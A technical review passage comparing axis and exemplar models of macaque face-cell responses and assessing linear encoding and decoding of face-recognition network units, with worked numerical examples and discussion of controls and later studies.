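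For the exemplar model, *x* was instead the distance between the viewed face and a stored face. The program fitted the stored face's 50 coordinates and the four coefficients in the same way. It kept the stored face within a distance of 2 from the average face, because a very distant stored face could make the exemplar model behave like an axis model. Apart from this limit, the exemplar model had at least as much freedom to fit the data as the axis model.

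Chang and Tsao then tested both models on the remaining 100 faces, which they had shown ten times as often as the others to get more reliable averages. To estimate the noise ceiling, they split the repeats in half, used the average responses in one half to predict those in the other, and corrected for the smaller number of repeats in each half. The table gives averages over cells. The comparison between the axis and exemplar models used 32 cells.

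| Predictor of the cells' responses | Explained variance | Share of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Axis model, 50 AAM numbers | 56.9% | 80% |
| Exemplar model, 50 AAM numbers | 41.7% | 59% |
| 52 units of a face-identification network | 30.2% | 42% |
| Axis model, 50 eigenface scores | 29.9% | 42% |
| Noise ceiling | 71.1% | 100% |

The exemplar model scores fairly well because distance to a stored face changes steadily as faces move towards it, so the predicted response is close to a ramp. The axis model's 15-point advantage comes from the cases where the two models' predictions differ. But the axis model still left about a fifth of the predictable variance unexplained, and this remainder cannot be noise because it repeats from one set of trials to the next.

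Using more eigenface scores did not close the gap. Doubling their number to 100 raised the model's score only to 31 percent, and using 200 lowered it to 23 percent, because the model began to fit noise in the training responses. A face cell's code is therefore simple only when faces are described in suitable coordinates.

Chang and Tsao trained the small network in the table to identify 500 people in nine views and nine positions. It made errors on fewer than 1 percent of validation images. They picked 52 of its 500 output units at random, predicted each cell's response from a weighted sum of the units' responses, and averaged the results over 100 random selections. When they used 200 units instead, the score fell to 18 percent, again because of overfitting.

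If the 52 units had responded linearly to the face vector, with axes that spanned all 50 dimensions, a weighted sum of their responses could have reproduced any weighted sum of the vector's components. The units would then have predicted the cells about as well as a purely linear version of the axis model. Their low score suggests that some of the information that drives the cells was missing from the units, weak, or present only in nonlinear form. The individual units may still have preferred axes, since Chang and Tsao found that an axis model fitted the units better than an exemplar model.

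A small network with one unit per person is not very representative of face-recognition networks in general. The AAM's advantage also does not hold over every kind of network, since the object-recognition network CORnet-Z matched the AAM on some image sets in the later comparison by Chang and colleagues.

Chang and Tsao also contrast their result, 80 percent of the noise ceiling, with the 48.5 percent that an earlier team achieved in IT cortex using a network trained on objects. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for noise in the cells' responses but not for the difficulty of the images. Frontal faces that differ only in shape and skin vary much less than pictures of many kinds of objects, so a simple model can more easily do well on them.

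### Working back from the cells to the face

For decoding, Chang and Tsao used linear regression to estimate each of the 50 numbers from the responses of all 205 cells:

*f*ⱼ = *k*ⱼ₀ + *k*ⱼ₁*r*₁ + … + *k*ⱼ,₂₀₅*r*₂₀₅.

They fitted the coefficients on 1,999 faces, estimated the vector of the remaining face, and repeated this for every face. AM cells gave better estimates of appearance, and ML/MF cells gave better estimates of shape. Faces reconstructed from the estimated vectors strongly resembled the originals, particularly when cells from both regions were used.

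To score accuracy objectively, they picked a number of faces at random, estimated the vector of one, and checked whether the closest actual vector belonged to that face. With 40 faces, the answer was correct about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent by guessing. Choosing the training face that had evoked the most similar responses was much less accurate.

They also asked 78 people which of two faces looked more like a reconstruction. People chose correctly 88 percent of the time when the wrong face was random, and 70 percent of the time when it was whichever of 39 other faces was closest to the reconstruction. Guessing would give 50 percent in both cases.

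These results show how much information the cells carry about a face, but they do little to show whether the cells use axes or exemplars. The squared distance from a face **f** to a stored face **e** is |**f**|² − 2**e**·**f** + |**e**|². Subtracting the squared distances for two different stored faces removes |**f**|² and leaves a linear function of **f**. A population of exemplar cells can therefore also support linear decoding. When Chang and Tsao simulated 2,000 exemplar cells and applied PCA to their responses, the first 40 components were very nearly linear in the face vector, although no single cell was.

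*The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding* makes a similar point with real cells. A classifier using the responses of 57 cells in ML could tell 12 human faces apart better than chance in all four combinations of size and orientation, including those with upside-down faces. But the experiment could not distinguish tuning around an average face from a code based on features.

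Chang and Tsao use simulations to argue that axes have practical advantages for later brain areas. They trained a one-layer network to identify 200 faces from axis cells or exemplar cells. With 200 input cells and little noise, exemplar cells did better when the face space had few dimensions, and the two did about equally well above six dimensions. With only ten input cells, or with a lot of noise, axis cells did better once the space had more than three dimensions. These results give a reason a brain might use axes, but they are not evidence that one does.

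### Faces in profile

All these results came from frontal faces. Chang and Tsao also recorded from 46 AM cells while showing 2,000 profile faces mixed in with the frontal ones. Each profile was given the same coordinates as the frontal view of that face, so a cell that encoded identity the same way across views would have the same STA for both views.

The frontal and profile STAs were highly correlated for the appearance dimensions, most strongly in cells tuned more to appearance than to shape. Responses to profiles also formed ramps. Decoding with a single set of regression coefficients, fitted to both views together, identified frontal and profile faces well above chance. The cells' axes are therefore similar for frontal and profile views, at least for appearance. The experiment did not vary lighting, expression or partial covering of the face, and Chang and Tsao only suggest that the code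 would also tolerate changes in lighting and covering.

### What result would have counted against the model?

Rossion and Taubert's question about round fruit is part of a broader objection that Chang and Tsao never stated a null hypothesis, meaning a condition under which encoding or decoding should fail. Rossion and Taubert suspect that almost any space with 50 dimensions might have succeeded.

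The experiment partly addresses this, because its tests could have given poor results and did for some of the alternatives. Chang and Tsao scored their encoding models on faces they had not used for fitting, so extra dimensions could not raise the score merely by fitting noise. Eigenfaces also had 50 dimensions but explained only about half as much variance, and the simulated exemplar cells would have failed the flatness test.

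Eigenfaces are derived from faces, and Chang and Tsao did not test whether the cells also had axes for a matched set of non-face objects. Shi and colleagues later ran a similar test and found that the axes estimated from objects were uncorrelated with those estimated from faces. A cell's axis for faces is therefore not simply a general preference that could be measured with any set of images.

Rossion and Taubert also ask why decoding should improve when the experimenters pool cells from two monkeys. More cells with different axes provide more information about the face, whichever animal they come from. Pooling is a problem only if the decoder is meant to model one brain. Chang and Tsao acknowledge that they recorded the cells one after another, whereas a brain would have to use cells firing at the same time. Noise shared between such cells could make the face harder or easier to decode.

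Rossion and Taubert call the idea of one neuron for one face a straw man, since researchers had proposed population codes for faces decades earlier. A 1992 study found that two axes explained most of the variation in response patterns across IT cells. This history weakens the claim that the axis code overturned a consensus, but it does not affect the comparison with the exemplar model, because each simulated exemplar cell responded to many faces.

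Rossion and Taubert doubt that these cells matter for recognising individuals, citing studies of behaviour and brain damage. Monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell other monkeys' faces apart in the laboratory, and they do worse when the pictures are new. In some studies, they recognise upside-down faces as well as upright ones, whereas people are much worse at recognising upside-down faces. Most of the monkey's face patches lie in the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the temporal lobe. Destroying this sulcus on both sides of the brain had only a small effect on face recognition but severely impaired monkeys' ability to judge where someone was looking.

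Rossion and Taubert compare the experiment to reconstructing spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex. Success would not explain how people understand language.

This argument limits what we can conclude from the recordings about human face recognition, and it is stronger because the experiment included no recognition task. The lesion evidence is less decisive, because Rossion and Taubert themselves say that the monkey's face network includes a small region outside the sulcus. None of this affects the narrower finding about how the firing of certain cells depends on the face shown. Another limit, which She and colleagues note, is that before their 2024 study researchers had examined the axis code only with unfamiliar faces.

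### Tuning around the average face

Some recordings also challenge the axis model because they show a different response pattern. In 2006, Leopold and colleagues reported that cells in anterior IT cortex were most often tuned around the average face. Giese and Leopold (2005) had found that a model in which cells respond to the difference between a face and the average fitted IT recordings better than one based on stored examples.

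Chang and Tsao acknowledge that their results are inconsistent with the 2006 study, but point out that it did not specifically target AM. That reply is much weaker now that *Dynamic Suppression of Average Facial Structure Shapes Neural Tuning* (Koyano, Jones and colleagues, 2021) has reported robust tuning around the average face in AM, ML and AF, all targeted using brain imaging. The cells first responded to the face, and their firing then dropped selectively for faces close to the average. Control experiments ruled out short-term adaptation as the cause. The spikes of different cells also became more synchronised as the firing dropped, which Koyano and colleagues take as a sign of active inhibition.

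Gregg, Koyano and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing visual responses in frontal versus temporal cortex macaque face patch neurons*, again found V-shaped tuning in AM, as well as in the neighboring perirhinal cortex and two face patches in the frontal lobe. They used monkey and human faces, including caricatures and "antifaces", which lie on the opposite side of the average face from a given person's face. The two later studies share members with the 2006 team, so they are more replications with better-targeted electrodes than independent confirmations.

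Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of faces. Koyano and colleagues varied how strongly each face expressed an identity, from close to the average to highly distinctive. Few of Chang and Tsao's 2,000 random faces could have been close to the average, because all 50 numbers describing such a face must be small. Weaker firing for near-average faces would therefore barely have affected their results for that set.

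Responses to the 144 faces made for each cell are harder to reconcile with a strong V, because those faces included some close to the average. If a cell's firing were proportional to distance from the average face, its mean response would have been about twice as high at the ends of the orthogonal direction as in the middle, but Chang and Tsao measured almost no change. Their exemplar model could also have fit such a cell, with the average face as the stored face and a response that rises with distance, but it predicted responses less well than the axis model did.

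Distance from the average face therefore cannot have been the main influence on these cells' spike counts. It could still have had a weaker effect, only in the later part of the response. Chang and Tsao showed each face for 150 milliseconds and counted spikes over a single window from 50 to 300 milliseconds, which would have mixed an early ramp with a later dip around the average.

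## Predicting network responses from face vectors

Dong and colleagues tested whether networks encode faces linearly by trying to predict the response of every unit in a layer from the face vector. Their main model was a weighted sum, without the cubic curve that Chang and Tsao included for face cells.

### The encoding model

For *n* face images and a layer of *m* units, the layer equation **r** = T**f** + **b** becomes

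R = TP + **b1**ᵀ.

R is an *m* × *n* matrix of responses, with one column for each image, and P is a 50 × *n* matrix whose columns are the face vectors. T is again the *m* × 50 matrix of weights, and **1**ᵀ is a row of *n* ones that copies the *m* constants in **b** into every column. For a layer of 512 units and 10,000 images, R contains 5.12 million responses, and the model has 512 × 51 = 26,112 adjustable numbers to predict them.

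One unit's weights have no effect on the prediction for another, so fitting a layer means fitting each unit separately. Dong and colleagues report only that they solved the equation for T and **b**. The usual method is least squares, which finds the weights **t** and constant *b* that minimise the sum of squared errors over the training images,

Σ (*r*ᵢ − **t**·**p**ᵢ − *b*)²,

where *r*ᵢ is the unit's response to image *i* and **p**ᵢ is the face vector of that image. The solution is

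**t** = C⁻¹**c** and *b* = *r̄* − **t**·**p̄**,

where *r̄* and **p̄** are averages over the training images. The vector **c** lists the covariance of the response with each of the 50 numbers, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. C is the 50 × 50 matrix of covariances among the 50 numbers themselves.

Chang and Tsao removed the correlations among the 50 numbers in their stimulus set. Dong and colleagues do not report doing this, but multiplying by C⁻¹ corrects for the correlations, which the spike-triggered average does not do.

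Suppose a face space has two dimensions, width *w* and skin tone *s*, and a unit's response is 2*w* + *s* + 1, or zero if that total is negative. Four faces are available for fitting the model and four for testing it.

| Face (*w*, *s*) | Used for | Actual response | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | fitting | 4 | 3.5 |
| (1, −1) | fitting | 2 | 2.5 |
| (−1, 1) | fitting | 0 | 0.5 |
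| (−1, −1) | fitting | 0 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0) | testing | 5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 2) | testing | 3 | 2.5 |
| (0, −2) | testing | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−2, 0) | testing | 0 | −1.5 |

In the four fitting faces, *w* and *s* are uncorrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each weight is therefore the average of the response times its coordinate. For *w* this is (4 + 2 − 0 − 0)/4 = 1.5, and for *s* it is (4 − 2 + 0 − 0)/4 = 0.5. The constant is the average response, 1.5, so the fitted model is 1.5*w* + 0.5*s* + 1.5.

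On the fitting faces, the squared errors add up to 1 and the squared deviations of the responses from their mean add up to 11, so the model explains 1 − 1/11, or 91 percent, of the variance. On the test faces, the sums are 3 and 18, and the explained variance drops to 83 percent. The largest error is for the face at (−2, 0), where the unit's response is zero but the linear model predicts a negative value.

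### Why the score needs new faces

With 51 adjustable numbers per unit, the model can normally fit any 51 responses perfectly, even random ones. If the responses are unrelated to the face vectors, a model fitted to *n* images still explains about 50/(*n* − 1) of the variance in the responses to those images. That is half the variance with 101 images and 0.5 percent with 10,000.

Dong and colleagues had thousands of training images in every test, so overfitting of this kind could not have raised their scores much. The choice of test images matters more in their experiments because it determines how much the new faces differ from the training faces. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compares 38 network models as predictors of brain responses. It notes that researchers often test on held-out images of the same kind as the training images, which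 guards against overfitting but doesn't show whether the predictions would hold for other kinds of images.

### Six networks and three collections of faces

The networks had different designs, and the oldest, DeepID, dates from 2014.

| Network | Design |
|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 13 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers |
| DeepID | 4 convolutional layers and 1 fully connected layer |
| ResNet-Face | Based on the object-recognition network ResNet |
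| SphereFace | 20 convolutional layers and 1 fully connected layer |
| Light-CNN | 29 layers, designed for training sets with many wrong labels |
| ArcFace | 18 convolutional layers and 1 fully connected layer |

Dong and colleagues used only VGG-Face for the Multi-PIE images. They recorded from its last convolutional layer (layer 13) and both fully connected layers (14 and 15). For LFW and MegaFace, they recorded from the last layer before classification in all six networks.

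They divided the Multi-PIE images into training and test sets in five ways. The image counts below follow from the size of the collection.

| Split | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30°, −15°, 0° and 45° (9,960) | −45°, 15° and 30° (7,470) |
| 2 | −30°, −15°, 0°, 30° and 45° (12,450) | −45° and 15° (4,980) |
| 3 | Six random lighting conditions for each person (10,458) | The other four (6,972) |
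| 4 | −45°, 15° and 30° (7,470) | −30°, −15°, 0° and 45° (9,960) |
| 5 | Three random angles for each person (7,470) | The other four (9,960) |

Splits 1, 2 and 4 are demanding because each tests the model on an angle beyond the range it was fitted to. But all five splits use the same 249 people for both fitting and testing, so they don't test whether the weights also work for people the model was not fitted to.

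For each split, Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned VGG-Face on the rendered training faces. In one version they adjusted only the classification layer, which left layers 13 to 15 unchanged, and in the other they adjusted the whole network.

For LFW and MegaFace, they used the networks without further training. They chose 6,000 pairs of images from each collection, half of which showed the same person twice. In a ten-fold test, they divided the data into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. They do not report whether they kept all the photographs of each MegaFace person in one part. The 6,000 MegaFace pairs came from only 4,000 images, so if they divided the pairs at random, many test images would also have appeared in training. With so few weights per unit, this overlap would have had little effect on the fit.

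### The correlations

Dong and colleagues scored each unit by the correlation between its predicted and actual responses to the test images, then averaged over units. They used Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the predicted and actual responses follow a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's, which measures only how well their rank orders agree. Both equal 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

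| Images | Network and layer | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-PIE | VGG-Face, layer 14 | About 0.6 |
| Multi-PIE | VGG-Face, layer 15 | Close to 0.4 |
| LFW and MegaFace | All six networks, last layer before classification | Above 0.4 in most cases |
| LFW and MegaFace | ResNet-Face, SphereFace, Light-CNN and ArcFace | Close to 0.6 or higher |

The Multi-PIE figures are averages over the five splits, so they do not show whether prediction was worse at unfamiliar angles. The figures were about the same for both versions of VGG-Face, so training the whole network on rendered faces did not make its units noticeably more linear in the AAM's coordinates.

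The four newer networks also varied less from unit to unit. Dong and colleagues conclude that the linear model tends to suit recent networks better, and that linear encoding should be "an inherent property of face recognition DNNs [deep neural networks] in general". The variety of designs partly supports the second claim, since the result does not depend on one arrangement of layers. But all six networks are convolutional and learned from faces, so the comparison cannot show whether training on faces makes the units linear. The newer networks also differ from the older ones in depth, training data and training method, any of which could account for their higher scores.

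### What a correlation of 0.6 means

The square of Pearson's correlation is the share of the variance in the responses that a straight-line fit to the predictions could explain. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 36 percent and a correlation of 0.4 to 16 percent. These figures slightly overstate how much the predictions themselves explain, because correlation ignores errors in their average level and scale. In the two-dimensional example above, the correlation on the test faces is 0.95, which corresponds to 90 percent, but the unadjusted predictions explain only 83 percent.

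Averaging over units introduces a small error in the other direction, because the average of the squared correlations is higher than the square of the average correlation. For example, if the correlations had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average square would be 0.37 instead of 0.36. The linear model therefore explains roughly a third of the variance in a typical unit of the best-fitting networks, and well under a fifth in layer 15 of VGG-Face.

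Dong and colleagues describe these correlations as strong and point out that most are statistically significant. In each network, more than 94 percent had a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a correlation that large would occur less than once in a hundred times if there were no relation. But a significant linear trend may account for very little of a unit's response. With the 1,200 or so images in one LFW test set, a correlation of only 0.075 would pass this threshold, and it would explain about half a percent of the variance. The axis model, which Dong and colleagues judge a failure, also gave significant correlations for more than 80 percent of units.

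A network's responses do not vary between repeats, so its noise ceiling is 100 percent, compared with 71 percent for Chang and Tsao's face cells. The 50 numbers also determine the whole rendered image, so explained variance here measures how close each unit's response is to a linear function of those numbers, and nearly two thirds of the variance in these units is nonlinear.

The axis model with its cubic curve reached 80 percent of the noise ceiling for the monkey cells. The monkeys in that test saw only frontal faces, while the networks saw faces that varied in head angle and lighting, so the networks' much lower scores are not good evidence that their units are less linear than the cells.

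The range of faces tested can greatly change how much of the variance in the same unit's response a linear fit explains. Suppose that the response is the square of one coordinate. If that coordinate is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best straight line is flat and explains none of the variance. If it is spread evenly from 1 to 2, the best straight line explains 99 percent. A figure of 36 percent therefore depends on both the unit and the faces tested, and frontal faces alone might have given a higher or lower figure.

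### Controls

Several checks could show what produces the correlation of 0.6. Dong and colleagues made few of them.

| Check | What it would reveal | In the 2019 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| New images | Whether the model overfits | Yes |
| New people | Whether the weights work for strangers | Not on Multi-PIE |
| Shuffled face vectors | What score arises by chance | None reported |
| Raw pixels instead of units | How much linearity the images already have | None reported |
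| An untrained network | How much comes from the layers alone | None reported |
| A network trained on objects | Whether training on faces matters | None reported |
| Nonlinear regression | How much more the face vector could predict | Only a cubic curve after the linear fit |

To shuffle the face vectors, an experimenter pairs each response with the vector of a randomly chosen face and repeats the whole analysis. Daube, Xu and colleagues used this method in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (2021) when they predicted people's ratings of faces from network responses. They counted a score as above the noise only if it exceeded 95 percent of the scores from shuffled data. Dong and colleagues' correlations would almost certainly pass this test because they had so many training images.

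A more revealing shuffle for Multi-PIE would swap vectors only between people photographed from the same angle under the same lighting. The shuffled vectors would still match the angle and lighting but not the person, so any remaining correlation would come from those conditions.

Raw pixels are a useful baseline because the image may be partly linear in the face vector. An AAM face with a fixed shape is exactly linear in the appearance scores, and small changes in shape alter most pixels smoothly. If the face vector's 50 numbers predicted the pixels about as well as they predict the units, the network's layers would have added little linearity. In a related test, Daube and colleagues found that the first 512 principal components of the pixels predicted people's ratings almost as well as the best of five trained networks.

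Testing the claim about face recognition in particular requires networks that were not trained on faces. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* compares networks trained on faces with one trained on general photographs, one trained on flowers and one with no training. It compares the tuning of their units with that of monkey face cells, but does not report explained variance for a linear model. The higher layers of the networks trained on general photographs and flowers also resembled the face patch AM to some extent, but their tuning to facial features carried over less well from frontal to turned faces. The untrained network was mostly a poor match but came surprisingly close on some measures, so some resemblance to face cells does not require experience with faces.

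Guo and colleagues give another reason to include an object-trained network. For pairs of frontal faces chosen because their networks' predictions differed, a network trained only to classify objects predicted people's similarity judgments better than one trained to identify synthetic faces.

Dong and colleagues tried nonlinear regression by passing the linear predictions through a cubic curve, but it made no difference. This rules out a simple explanation in which each unit follows one weighted sum but levels off or steepens at the extremes. The similar Pearson and Spearman coefficients are further evidence against that explanation, since a strongly curved but steadily rising relation would have lowered Pearson's coefficient more.

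But a curve applied to the linear prediction cannot capture a unit whose response to one feature depends on another. If a unit's response is the product of width and skin tone, and the two vary independently around zero, the linear prediction is the same for every face and no curve can improve it. A better comparison would add the squares and pairwise products of the 50 numbers to the regression. That makes 1,325 weights per unit, which several thousand images could support. For a related problem, Anand, Sen and Roy (2021), in *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping*, train a small neural network to predict brain responses from the activity of a larger one. A model this flexible would show how much of the missing variance is predictable with the available images.

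### Tests on newer networks

The six networks that Dong and colleagues tested are old. Many newer vision systems are transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them, whereas convolutional networks start with small regions of the image.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fitted the same kind of encoding model to several transformers. These are general-purpose vision networks, not face-recognition networks, but the experiments include the untrained controls missing from the 2019 work. They call the score "reverse predictivity" because researchers more often do the reverse and decode known properties from the responses. The score is the variance explained across the whole layer, so units with highly variable responses count for more, whereas Dong and colleagues' averages weight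 every unit equally.

Their main face test used 20,000 photographs from the CelebA collection, each described by 40 yes-or-no attributes. They also generated cartoon faces from 15 numbers, such as face size, eye spacing and skin colour. DINOv3 is a transformer trained on images without labels, and CLIP is trained on images paired with text. The table gives the share of variance explained.

| Network | Images | Trained | Untrained |
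|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, summary output | CelebA | 17.0% | 6.7% |
| DINOv3, average over patches | CelebA | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| CLIP | CelebA | 19.2% | 10.6% |
| DINOv3 | Cartoon faces | 47% | 34% |

The CelebA scores are not directly comparable with the 36 percent from 2019, because the photographs differ in many ways that the 40 attributes do not describe. The cartoon test is closer in design to Dong and colleagues' experiment, because its 15 numbers determine the whole image. In that test, the untrained network scored nearly three quarters as high as the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that the position, size and colour of one large face dominate the pixels, so even layers with random weights preserve them, but they did not test this explanation. The AAM faces were aligned, which removes most differences in position and size, but head angle and lighting still varied. An untrained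 VGG-Face might therefore have scored anywhere from near zero to nearly as high as the trained network.

Training lowered the score for some simple images. For computer-generated pictures of single objects on a plain background, scene properties explained 11 percent of the variance in trained DINOv3, 67 percent in the untrained version, and 84 percent in the raw pixels. Decoding was equally accurate from both versions of the network. An untrained network can thus score highly if its responses stay close to its input.

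Kutluozen and colleagues also point out an upper limit that has nothing to do with noise. Predictions made from *k* numbers can vary along at most *k* directions in the space of responses. The explained variance for the layer therefore cannot exceed

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where *d* is the number of units and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components of the responses, from largest to smallest. If a layer of 512 units spread its variance evenly over 512 directions, 50 numbers could explain at most 10 percent of it. On CelebA, the limit for the trained networks was between 61 and 69 percent, and the attributes reached 28 to 36 percent of that limit.

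The same calculation would help to interpret the 2019 scores. AAM-rendered faces have only 50 dimensions, so a perfectly linear layer's responses to them would vary along only 50 directions. Variance beyond those 50 would indicate that the network maps the faces nonlinearly into extra dimensions, and any remaining shortfall in the scores would come from nonlinearity within the main 50 directions. Dong and colleagues report only correlations, which do not separate these two effects.

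Training can strongly affect how well a linear model predicts a network's responses without affecting what a decoder can recover. In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues trained small networks to report two hidden coordinates from a nonlinear mixture of them. A linear decoder recovered the coordinates perfectly in every case, but the coordinates explained 99 percent of the variance in the responses when training penalized large weights and 78 percent when it did not. Among real networks tested with cartoon scenes of people and animals, the largest DINOv3 model allowed better decoding than the smallest, but the explained variance was 17 percent, compared with 26 percent for the smallest. The better fit that Dong and colleagues found for newer networks therefore need not continue as networks grow.

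Evidence from face-recognition transformers is less direct. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) studied four face-recognition networks, two convolutional and two transformers. It used least squares to map each network's embedding, the list of 512 numbers it produces for a face image, onto the embedding of a general image network such as CLIP. On CelebA, the researchers fitted the map with 28,031 images and tested it on 11,969 images of other people.

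They then searched the mapped embeddings with written descriptions such as "a person wearing eyeglasses". On a scale where 1 means every matching face ranks first, embeddings from the transformer AdaFace-ViT scored 0.54 after mapping to CLIP, almost the same as CLIP's own embeddings (0.56). A random map scored 0.20, no better than chance. The two networks' codes are therefore close to linearly related in the respects that matter for this search.

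Such a relation would let a linear result carry over between networks. If **r** = T**f** + **b** held for one network and a second network's responses were W**r**, the second network's responses would also be linear in the face vector, with weights WT. But Rubab and colleagues did not fit face vectors, and a search can succeed without the map explaining most of the variance.

Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, studied directions in the embeddings of two convolutional and two transformer-based face-recognition networks. They trained another network to approximate each embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large set, then looked for vectors associated with descriptions such as having a beard. Adding one of these vectors to an embedding and turning the result back into an image could strengthen the corresponding feature with little effect on identity matching. This suggests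 that some facial features have approximately fixed directions in the code, as a linear model requires. In a fully linear code, subtracting a vector would also have an equal and opposite effect to adding it, but Todorov and colleagues do not assume this. They also rescale each edited embedding to length 1, so their edits move embeddings along the surface of a sphere instead of in a straight line.

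Networks also differ in which features affect their embeddings. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, found that attributes such as hair colour and image contrast influence how faces are arranged in these spaces, but that the networks ignore some attributes more than others. Even if much of a face vector describes an attribute the network ignores, the vector can still support a good linear fit, because least squares can set the corresponding weights to zero. None of these studies of face-recognition networks measures how much of a unit's response a face vector predicts, so the 2019 correlations remain the most direct evidence on that point.

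## Decoding faces from network responses, and what recognition scores add

Each correlation between predicted and actual responses measures how well the linear model fits one unit. A decoder combines the responses of the whole layer, often hundreds of units, so it can work well even if the model fits every unit poorly.

### Two ways to build a linear decoder

The most direct method is to regress each entry of the face vector on the responses of all the units, as Chang and Tsao did with their 205 face cells. For a layer of *m* units, the decoder is

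**f̂** = S**r** + **d**,

where **f̂** is the estimated face vector, S is a 50 × *m* matrix of weights and **d** holds 50 constants, all fitted by least squares.

The alternative is to fit the encoding model first and then solve **r** = T**f** + **b** for **f**. T has more rows than columns, so it has no ordinary inverse, and real responses will not satisfy all *m* equations exactly. The usual solution is

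**f̂** = (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ(**r** − **b**),

which is the face vector whose predicted responses come closest to the actual ones. Dong and colleagues describe their decoding as inverting the encoding equation, without giving a formula. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, also start from the encoding equation, but they learn the weights and constants of the decoder from the responses, which amounts to regression.

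The two methods agree if the linear model holds exactly. Otherwise each response contains a residue that the face vector does not predict linearly. Inversion treats these residues as independent and equally large, whereas regression takes into account how they vary together. In the earlier example, one unit responds with face width plus lighting (*w* + *l*) and another with lighting alone. Regression can subtract the second response from the first to cancel the lighting. Inversion returns *w* + *l*, because the encoding weights for *w* are 1 and 0, so the second unit has no effect on the estimate. With enough training faces, regression should therefore do at least as well as inversion.

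### When a decoder is unstable

She and colleagues describe face cells with different preferred axes as together encoding face space in a linear subspace of the cells' possible response patterns. A decoder finds a face's coordinates within such a subspace, which is difficult if the responses hardly change along some direction of face space.

Suppose that two units respond with *r*₁ = *w* + *s* and *r*₂ = *w* + 1.1*s*, where *s* is skin tone. Their axes are almost parallel. Solving the equations gives

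*s* = 10(*r*₂ − *r*₁) and *w* = 11*r*₁ − 10*r*₂.

If a slight nonlinearity adds 0.1 to the second response, the estimate of skin tone is too high by 1 and the estimate of width is too low by 1. In a space where each coordinate has a variance of 1, these errors are as large as the typical difference between a face and the average.

In a full layer, the singular values of T measure how strongly the responses change along each of 50 perpendicular directions in face space. Inversion divides the error along each direction by that direction's singular value σ, so it multiplies errors by 100 along a direction with σ = 0.01.

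Regression has a similar problem because it has to invert the *m* × *m* covariance matrix of the responses. If a layer of 512 units were perfectly linear, its responses to rendered faces would vary along only 50 directions and this matrix would have no inverse. Infinitely many sets of weights would then fit the training faces equally well. This also happens if the units outnumber the training images. A convolutional layer can have tens of thousands of units, and the smallest Multi-PIE training set has 7,470 images.

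Regularization makes the solution stable by penalizing large values. For inversion, the penalty is a constant α times the squared length of the estimated face vector. The method multiplies errors by σ/(σ² + α) instead of 1/σ. With α = 0.01, a direction with σ = 1 is almost unaffected (0.99 instead of 1), but the factor for σ = 0.01 drops from 100 to 0.99. But estimates along the weak directions also shrink towards the average face. Ridge regression applies the same kind of penalty to the decoder's weights.

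Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, compared ridge regression with plain least squares for mapping one network's embeddings onto another's. With a tenth of the training data, ridge regression still gave an accuracy above 70 percent, while plain least squares overfitted. With enough data, plain least squares did better. The strength of the ridge penalty, α, also needs adjusting to the problem. Rubab and colleagues used one value of α throughout, and when they mapped the segmentation network SAM to the vision-language network InternVL3, the closest match was the right person 64 percent of the time with plain least squares and 18 percent with ridge.

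### Good decoding from modest encoding

In the best-fitting networks, the face vector explains roughly 36 percent of the variance in a typical unit. Suppose that each of 100 units responds with

*r* = *f* + *e*,

where *f* is a single feature with a variance of 0.36 and *e* is a residue with a variance of 0.64. Averaging the 100 responses leaves the feature unchanged. If the residues are independent, the variance of their average is only 0.64/100 = 0.0064, so the feature accounts for

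0.36 / (0.36 + 0.0064) = 98 percent

of the variance in the average. Every unit fits the encoding model modestly, yet together they reveal the feature almost perfectly.

The gain depends on how much of the variance not explained by the feature is shared between units. The table gives the fraction of the average's variance that the feature explains.

| Units averaged | Independent residues | Residues correlated at 0.1 | Identical residues |
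|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 10 | 85% | 75% | 36% |
| 100 | 98% | 84% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 85% | 36% |

Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the average doesn't improve much beyond 85 percent, however many units the layer has. If all the units share the same residue, averaging doesn't reduce it. Regression can still remove a shared residue if its size relative to the feature differs between units, as it does in the two units that respond to width and lighting.

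A real layer has to encode 50 features instead of one. With 512 units, there are about ten units per feature, and the table suggests that a decoder could explain about 85 percent of the variance in each feature. With 4,096 units, the figure rises to 98 percent. Units that mix several features do just as well, provided that their axes are equally strong and spread evenly across face space.

These figures assume independent residues, which is optimistic for a network because every residue is a nonlinear effect of the same 50 numbers. For example, if many units respond to a turned head in a similar nonlinear way, their residues will be correlated. Encoding scores alone therefore cannot determine how well a decoder will do, and its accuracy must be measured directly.

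### The 2019 reconstructions

Dong and colleagues decoded face vectors from the same network layers they used in their encoding tests, then used the AAM to render the estimated vectors as pictures. They present reconstructions of one face from Multi-PIE and one from MegaFace, and judge them similar to the originals. The reconstruction from Light-CNN is grey because that network takes grey images as input.

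They report no measure of decoding accuracy, and example pictures are weak evidence of it. An AAM draws a plausible face from almost any vector, and a decoder that has learned nothing can still return the average face, which resembles most faces to some degree. On Multi-PIE, a decoder that recovered only head angle and lighting would produce a picture that matched the original in both, and a viewer might easily accept it as the same person.

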